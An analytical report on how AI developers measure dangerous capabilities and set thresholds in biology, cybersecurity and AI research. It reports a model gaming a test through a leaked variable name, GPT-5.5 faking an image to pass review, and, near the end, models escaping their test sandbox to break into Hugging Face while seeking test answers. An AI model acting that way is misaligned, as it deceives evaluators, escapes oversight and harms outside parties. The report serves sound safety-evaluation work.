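The scoring makes this gap look larger than the difference in knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements, and the chance of judging each one correctly was independent of the others. Someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get all six right on about 22% of questions, and someone who judged 91% correctly would do so on about 57%. An advantage of 13 percentage points on each statement becomes one of 35 points on the test. Similarly, small improvements in each step of an attack can greatly increase the chance of completing it.

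Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused to answer. OpenAI ran its own 322-question version of the test and got 55.8% when it counted refusals as failures and 63.1% when it counted them as successes. It uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, because a model that refuses might know the answer.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this knowledge a novice can get from the models. They used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, typically one each, either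 with models or without.

With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

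The comparison may favor the novices, since they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also depend on just ten people. Still, the effect is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets.

On the eighth task, a long virology exercise, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could add. If so, much of the uplift on such a task comes from help finding the right source, which a knowledgeable friend could also provide. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

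Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what a novice will get from it, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

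### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

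The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers chose completion of the middle three as their primary outcome because together these tasks stand in for the essential laboratory work of producing a virus.

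| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
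| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row is the main result, and it is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

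The group with models did better on four of the five single tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where that group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. That comparison deserves less weight because the models might have affected who kept attending, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

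After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one in assembling DNA, more people reached it in the group with AI models. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones.

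### Better at the parts, no better at the set

These results are consistent because models helped most with growing cells, while novices mostly got stuck on the other core tasks. Of the 76 people without models, 42 grew cells, but only 5 of those 42 (12%) also completed the other two.

If models had raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else, about 8.2% of participants would have completed the set instead of 6.6%. In a group of 77, that is roughly six people instead of five. A trial would need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. This calculation assumes that the extra people who learned to grow cells were as good at the other tasks as those who would have learned without models. They were probably weaker, which would make the effect on the set even smaller.

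Models also gave less useful advice on the harder tasks. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but submitted correct requests at about the same rate.

The trial suggests that the bottleneck is hard to name in advance. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, although Hong and colleagues note that this was expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may have supplied some of what a mentor would. The trial doesn't refute OpenAI's hypothesis about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, since most participants failed at the laboratory work. But some failed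 at choosing what to use, which is closer to ordinary technical knowledge.

The VCT also does not test whether novices can notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer, as both groups in the trial had to do at the bench. Its questions come from experts, who have already noticed what matters and described it in technical language. Zhang and colleagues gave these questions to their novices, who could pass them on to a model. In the trial, forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although many VCT questions depend on one. Those who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

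The trial may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because better training might have helped and such a person might put more effort into learning to use the models than participants did in a four-hour course. In other ways, the trial was easier than the real task. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and let participants do the tasks separately, without carrying the product of one into the next. Completing the core set therefore falls short of completing a project. The trial also didn't measure how much a model would help with planning and combining the work.

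The VCT therefore gives an early warning for a novice threshold that requires a large increase in the number of people who succeed. When the test appeared in April 2025, the leading model already outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, but models of that generation had a modest estimated effect in the laboratory. The trial still gives little reassurance to a developer who would act on a doubling, because a doubling lies well inside its intervals.

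### What the trial can say about newer models

The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences. Such errors were one of the things that held participants back.

In the trial, 55% of novices could grow cells without models, so perfect help with that task could raise the success rate on the core set at most 1.8-fold. Perfect help with the other two tasks could raise it more than eightfold. If a newer model helped as much with growing cells as the 2025 models did, and doubled the share of successful cell growers who finished the other two tasks from 12% to 24%, about 16% of novices would complete the set. That is 2.5 times as many as with the internet alone.

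VCT scores would be a poor guide to whether this had happened. On OpenAI's version, Astra scored 55.8% and Sol 55.5%. SecureBio found that the two also scored about the same on a test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol), and that Astra did worse on another set of biology questions. But Astra improved on Sol in longer tasks. When SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, a version of Astra without trained refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This work is done on a computer, so it is weak evidence about laboratory work, but it suggests that scores on the question sets could stay flat while models became more useful.

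Repeating the laboratory trial for each new model would be a better check, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues began their trial on June 26, 2025, and published the results almost eight months later, on February 18, 2026.

### How OpenAI picks a passing score

OpenAI has to choose a threshold without waiting for trials like this. Its September report on Astra gave "indicative thresholds" for eight tests. Four relate to its High level, which concerns help for novices, and four to its Critical level, which concerns models that complete the whole production cycle alone and experts who develop new threats. The Astra scores below count refusals as successes on the High tests. On the Critical tests, they are the better of the scores from two versions of the model, one of them without trained refusals.

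| Level | What the test covers | Cut-off | Basis for the cut-off | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 63.1% |
| High | Errors in well-known published procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 45.4% |
| High | Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 90.0% |
| High | Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 63.5% |
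| Critical | Packaging of gene-delivery particles | 0.600 | Internal and external expert guidance | 0.528 |
| Critical | Effects of small changes to a human protein | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| Critical | Virus–host interactions | 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.45 |
| Critical | Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | The same, plus a simple statistical baseline | 12.58 |

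Astra passed three of the four High tests, and OpenAI again took the precaution of treating the model as High. One of those passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On the 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra fails the 80% cut-off if refusals count as wrong (63%) but passes if they count as right (90%) or are left out (86%).

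Oddly, Astra did better than most experts at finding subtle errors in unpublished procedures, but fell short of the cut-off on the test of egregious errors in common, published ones. The cut-offs come from different groups of people, and the 80th percentile of a group of 12 depends on its two or three best members. "Expert level" in laboratory troubleshooting may therefore mean different things on different tests.

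The High cut-offs at least refer to something people have done. For the Critical tests, OpenAI asked models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, using unpublished data for the three new tests so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to decide which score would be worrying. The surveyed experts could say what they would find alarming, but nobody has measured what a model that scores 0.60 enables a team to do. Both Astra and Sol would have exceeded a cut-off of 0.50 on the first test. On the other three, Astra's score is far enough from the cut-off that a moderate change in the experts' opinion wouldn't change the result.

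OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens as two of the important bottlenecks to the Critical level, and all four tests concern design. If design skill is necessary, a model that fails the tests probably can't do the whole job alone. Failure is weaker evidence that the model can't help an expert, who may already have that skill or specialised software that supplies it.

OpenAI also reported final results for two older Critical tests that it was retiring. In one, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, though the model wasn't told this. OpenAI discovered that some intermediate versions of the model had worked it out from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, compared with the cut-off of 30%. Astra itself scored 0% and Sol 7.6%.

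In the other test, models competed against a free design program to design DNA sequences. OpenAI set the cut-off at a 90% win rate, and Astra won 11.3% of the time. Another AI system judged the designs by predicting how they would behave, with no laboratory check, so a model could have improved its score by learning that system's mistakes. OpenAI based both cut-offs partly on a survey of 20 experts, but even perfectly chosen cut-offs would not have fixed either problem.

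### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic's recent models have come closer to its threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to stand in for scarce world-class specialists. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the threshold had been significant help to such attackers, Mythos 5 would apparently have crossed it. It did not cross the actual threshold because a model can help a team without being able to replace the specialist the team lacks. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, "with some uncertainty".

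Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public gets the same model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

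The laboratory evidence gives that doubt some support. A model that removed the last serious obstacle could greatly change the outcome while its scores on all the other skills stayed almost the same. Evaluators would predict this change only if they had been testing the right skill. Anthropic wouldn't need to predict it if testing each model before release showed when it had happened. Tests that take days can do this, but a laboratory trial whose results appear almost eight months after it begins is too slow when three versions of Mythos come out between June and November.

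## AI research: does automating tasks automate the job?

A developer's threshold for AI research is set on a whole job. To reach it, a model must replace researchers or greatly speed up their output. Tests of AI on other jobs are therefore relevant. In one test, experts rated GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's on 84.9% of separate office tasks. In another, the same model produced work a client would accept on only 6.3% of complete freelance projects.

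### Separate deliverables and finished projects

The office tasks come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations that consist mostly of computer work, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

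The other test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 complete freelance projects, most of which professionals had already done for clients. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took its freelancer 60 hours. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client ordered. Evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

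The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026, or about 38 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the model delivers | One product for one task | A complete commissioned project |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
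| What counts as success | At least as good as an expert's product | A client would accept it |
| Best score in the first results | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score in mid-2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

The gap between the best scores on GDPval and on the freelance projects grew from 45 percentage points to 69. But percentage points are a poor measure near 0% or 100%. Measured by the ratio of successes to failures, models are improving about equally fast at both, though they started much further behind on the projects. The best model on GDPval went from about 0.9 successes per failure to 5.6, a sixfold improvement. On the freelance projects, the best model went from one success for every 39 failures to one for about every five, a sevenfold improvement.

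Some of the improvement on the projects came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first tests gave models one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models.

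### Is it the length of the work or the kind of work?

The two tests cover different work, so the contrast between their results is weaker evidence than it seems that doing the parts is much easier than doing the whole. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The freelance projects lean towards design, video, audio and architecture, partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators could not easily judge on a website, such as back-end programming.

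The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project went up, so it decided not to calculate time horizons for this test. This suggests the projects aren't hard mainly because they have many steps, since models would then do worst on the longest ones. Current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

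The reasons for failure also suggest that most of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from what the models have to make, and less of it from the number of steps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* analyzed failed projects, some of which had more than one fault. It found poor quality, such as childish drawings, in 45.6% of them and incomplete work in 35.7%. Only 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changes shape between two views, which is the fault most clearly caused by putting parts together badly.

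Newer tests of long office work support this reading. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional tasks whose results can be checked. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, far above any score on the freelance projects. The choice between partial and full credit still matters. Astra's average score is 73.1%, presumably because it includes credit for unfinished work.

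Tests at the two levels can also rank models differently. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Astra with its predecessor Sol, Astra rated about 45 points lower on the firm's version of GDPval, which tests separate tasks, but about 90 points higher on multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol on the separate tasks and 63% on the long projects. Astra also took about half as many turns as Sol on the separate tasks, so its lower rating there may be due more to less checking and polishing than to less ability. A developer that tracked only separate tasks would have concluded that the new model was slightly worse at professional work.

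### Who grades the work

Whole-project tests are slow and expensive because judging a finished project takes skill. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both versions in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. The Center tuned the agent to match human verdicts on four older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%, and then tried it on two new ones.

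| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked models well but greatly overestimated the new ones. A developer with a trigger at 15% would have declared that both had crossed it, although human evaluators scored them at about half that level or less. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. An AI judge won't detect that kind of flaw if it can't use the design software properly.

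Human verdicts have limits too. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. On GDPval, where results are closer, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

### A finished project is still not a job

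Neither benchmark tests a whole job. Both give the model clear instructions, everything it needs and one attempt at each task. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's private software. When they gave models less context, performance fell. They also counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. A model with a perfect score could still be unable to do up to 40% of the work in some of those occupations.

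Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on these benchmarks would change jobs without eliminating them. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. This is reasonable, but it describes a company that keeps the same people and reorganises their work, without addressing how much more that company could produce, which is what matters for AI research.

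The freelance scores are also a poor guide to AI research. Opus 4.6 completed about 4% of the projects, yet Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. AI research involves a lot of programming and measurable results, while the freelance projects include work such as jewellery design. Anthropic's policy also covers automated research in other fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it thinks the work suits models' current strengths.

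### OpenAI's tests of AI research

OpenAI uses five sets of tasks to judge how close its models are to improving AI by themselves. It introduced them with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores for four.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
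| NanoGPT | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small model at a chosen skill within five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |

The fifth set consists of 72 problems from machine-learning competitions.

These tests replaced older ones that had stopped being useful. Models were nearing the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench. OPQA had a worse fault, which was that it contained problems no model could have solved under the test conditions. A low score might therefore have reassured a developer even if its model was very capable.

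OpenAI describes the new tasks as end-to-end, and they are much longer than exam questions. The debugging tasks took experienced researchers hours or days. But by the definitions used here they are still component tests, because fixing a bug is one step in a research project. OpenAI chose debugging because it expects models to improve at it before they improve at research in general, since debugging requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. Advocates of component thresholds would give the same reason.

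Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, compared with 28 for Sol. Astra's score was below the one OpenAI would treat as a sign that a model had reached its High level for self-improvement. How much this skill matters depends on how much of a researcher's time goes into debugging. If debugging takes 20% of her time, a model that cuts that time by 78% but doesn't help with her other work would make her about 1.2 times as fast.

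The NanoGPT score is easier to interpret because it is the share of training time a solution saves. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes training 3.6 times as fast, while Sol's makes it 1.1 times as fast. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a frontier run. A team can repeat a small run many times in an afternoon, but not a run that occupies most of a company's computers for months.

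The suite doesn't always rank larger models higher. GPT-5.6 Terra, which is smaller and cheaper than Sol, scored 14.5% on NanoGPT, 1.5 times Sol's score, and did slightly better than Sol on PostTrainBench Lite. OpenAI also combines the results into an index, on which Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Such an index can rise a lot while one ability stays very low, which matters if that ability is the bottleneck.

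In all five sets, the model works on a problem that somebody else has chosen. A research team also has to decide which experiments are worth running on its computers, and notice when a promising result is a mistake. OpenAI can use the tests to see that a model is becoming a very good assistant, which is roughly what High means, but not to establish that it has replaced the people who direct the work.

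### From faster coding to faster research

High scores on tasks don't measure how much faster people work with a model. METR measured this in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and for each task METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had cut their time by 20%.

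The trial used models from early 2025, and the developers already knew their code so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. METR's follow-up instead found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part, presumably to avoid doing some of their work without it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, set that result beside other estimates in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

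| Source of the estimate | What became faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, private estimate | All the human work in AI research | 1.7 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | Coding | 2 times |
| Survey inside Anthropic, April 2026 | Work by its own staff | 4 times (geometric mean) |

The highest figure comes from self-reports, which METR's first trial showed to be unreliable. Developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true speed-up would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether they did, since they used much better models and may have had more practice with them. On the other hand, METR's follow-up may have missed the people who gained most. The true speed-up is plausibly between 1.2 and 4 times.

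In the AI Futures Project's simplest forecasting model, the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) grows exponentially. METR's lowest figure, a speed-up of 1.04, is a gain of 0.04. Kokotajlo's figure, a speed-up of 2, is a gain of 1, which is 25 times as large, or 4.6 doublings. If the gain doubled every four months, a forecaster who started from METR's figure would expect each subsequent milestone about a year and a half later than a forecaster who started from Kokotajlo's.

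The group's forecasts have moved back and forth as it changed its mind about this. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, 2026, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Everyone who wrote that update thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

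OpenAI publishes a different kind of evidence, on how much its staff use its models. In the six months before July 2026, the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, researchers used more than twice as much model output per day as they ever had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI concedes that these figures "do not measure research progress on their own". People may use a tool heavily because it saves them time, because it is new or because their employer pays for it.

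### Why doubling productivity need not double progress

Even if we knew the true speed-up, it would still be a speed-up of researchers, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the progress of AI itself. The policy's example of a normal year can illustrate how large the difference might be.

In that example, computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would raise that to 81-fold. If AI doubles only the speed of efficiency research, while chip factories and data centres grow as before, efficiency rises 9-fold and the combined gain is 27-fold. To reach 81-fold, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which means doing three years of research in one.

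Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A team that writes code twice as fast still has to wait for its experiments. Economists often describe such a situation with a formula in which each input matters but neither can fully replace the other:

Pace of research = √(researchers' output × computing power for experiments)

Weighting the two inputs equally is an assumption, and nobody has measured the right weighting for AI. The results below use equal weights and assume no extra computing power.

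| Increase in researchers' output | Pace of efficiency research | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Even if the Anthropic survey were exactly right and applied to all research work, progress would be only 50% faster. Meeting the acceleration test would take a ninefold increase in researchers' output.

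This calculation could underestimate AI's effect, because models can also reduce the computing power that research needs. Better low-level code lets every experiment use less, and a model with good judgement might skip the experiments that were never going to work. If AI tripled researchers' output and also cut the computing power needed per experiment to a third, the pace of efficiency research would triple and overall progress would double. KernelGen may therefore be a more important test than the debugging one, because faster kernels save computing power, which stays scarce even as faster debugging and other help from models make research labour abundant.

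Running the models also uses computing power. OpenAI hasn't published the share of computing power behind its 100-fold increase, but if that share had grown from 0.1% to 10%, the models would have taken about a tenth of the computing power otherwise available for experiments.

### How Anthropic has applied its threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic formally determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's earlier threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work, but such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective.

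Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the determination alone. Under the policy then in force, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its determination. Anthropic therefore did much of what the threshold would have required without deciding that a model had crossed it.

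That was sensible, because the question was a poor basis for a safeguard. "Entry-level researcher" is an imprecise standard, since junior researchers differ and much of their value lies in what they learn in their first year. Anthropic could have run a true whole-task test by giving a model a new employee's assignments for several months and recording how much help it needed, but by the end of the test the company would have been using a more capable model.

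The present threshold avoids some of these difficulties but adds others. Replacing the whole research staff is a clearer condition than replacing one junior member, since a company would surely notice if it no longer needed any researchers. The acceleration test lets Anthropic act on either an observed or an expected doubling in the pace of progress. An observed doubling would be more convincing, but the new pace has to last for some time before anyone can distinguish it from a few good months. Predicting a doubling relies on estimates like those in the tables above, where the highest speed-up is nearly four times the lowest and the formula connecting speed-ups to progress is a guess.

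The answer matters because Anthropic has committed to delaying development as needed if it has a model beyond this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

### Danger before the job disappears

On the assumptions above, AI research could become dangerously fast while people still do part of it. Progress doubles in speed when researchers produce nine times as much. If AI does some of their work instantly and they do the rest at their old speed, they reach that point when only one ninth of the work is left to them. Automating half the work would double the speed of research if nothing else limited it, but it falls far short of that once experiments and the growth of computing power are taken into account. If AI also makes experiments three times cheaper, progress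 can double in speed with as much as a third of the work still left to researchers.

So acceleration would probably come before full replacement, but perhaps not long before. A developer that waited for a model to replace its last researcher could miss the period in which AI does between two thirds and nine tenths of the work and the pace of progress has already doubled. How long this period lasts depends on how quickly models learn the remaining tasks, which are likely to be the hardest for them.

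The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts coding as automated once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be valuable at that point. If losing the AI would cut the company's output by 80% and losing the engineers would cut it by 60%, the company has reached the milestone, although its models are far from able to replace the engineers. This threshold measures how much a company depends on AI, and managers could roughly judge whether their company had reached it without running any benchmarks.

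Dependence on a model also creates a risk of sabotage, regardless of how much the model speeds up work. A model that writes much of a company's code and analyses its experiments has many opportunities for sabotage, especially once staff have stopped checking everything. It can cross Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage long before it can replace any of the staff.

This danger depends on how much access people give the model, so benchmarks of research skill are a weak guide to it. OpenAI's figures on use are more informative here. A 100-fold rise in the share of research computing power that goes to coding models is good evidence that people are handing over more of the work, though not that research is moving faster.

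## How triggers have worked in practice

A trigger is useful only if it gives a developer time to put safeguards in place before the danger arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI have now made enough decisions about triggers for outsiders to judge whether theirs meet that standard.

| Date | Decision | Main evidence | Timing of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies its stronger weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could no longer rule out the danger | In place at release |
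| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology | Precaution, without proof that it helped novices enough | In place at release, a month after a public warning |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | Precaution, after scores on hacking puzzles rose quickly | About two months after a public warning |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected companies | Its hacking ability | Limits in force from the start |
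| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Preliminary tests and experts' assessments | Some work paused at once |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Exploits | Launch by September 3 |

The companies based their ratings on tests of component skills, on experts' judgement, or on no longer being able to show through testing that a model was safe. None of the ratings depended on a model completing the whole harmful task.

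OpenAI got some advance warning by tracking how fast scores were rising. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was already "planning and evaluating as though each new model" could reach the High threshold. That threshold requires cyber safeguards only before release, and OpenAI decides when to release a model, so the warning came early enough.

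Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though no cyber threshold required it to. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), Anthropic gave access only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies, and was the first AI company to do this with a new model. That was a cautious decision, but a company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model without breaking a policy that had no cyber threshold.

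OpenAI had much less notice with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a few days of testing led the company to conclude on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were ready. The formal rating came 25 days after the announcement.

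The safeguards took longer to build than those 25 days suggest. OpenAI had started work after a security incident in July, when it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It restarted a large training run only on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller runs on September 1. The company also had to define the safeguards for a Critical model while building them. The August alarm didn't leave OpenAI enough time, so it made more by stopping part of its work.

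### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident is the best candidate for a late alarm. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

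OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never meant to release. Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, reproduced part of the attack, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI's account gives no rating for Internal Model 1, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company, describes as "of unknown capability" at the time of the tests.

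The existing tests had measured ability fairly well. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes for Epoch AI that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like this. Sol's High rating was a fair warning too. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and these models were still inside the company. OpenAI had reduced their refusals to find out how much they could do.

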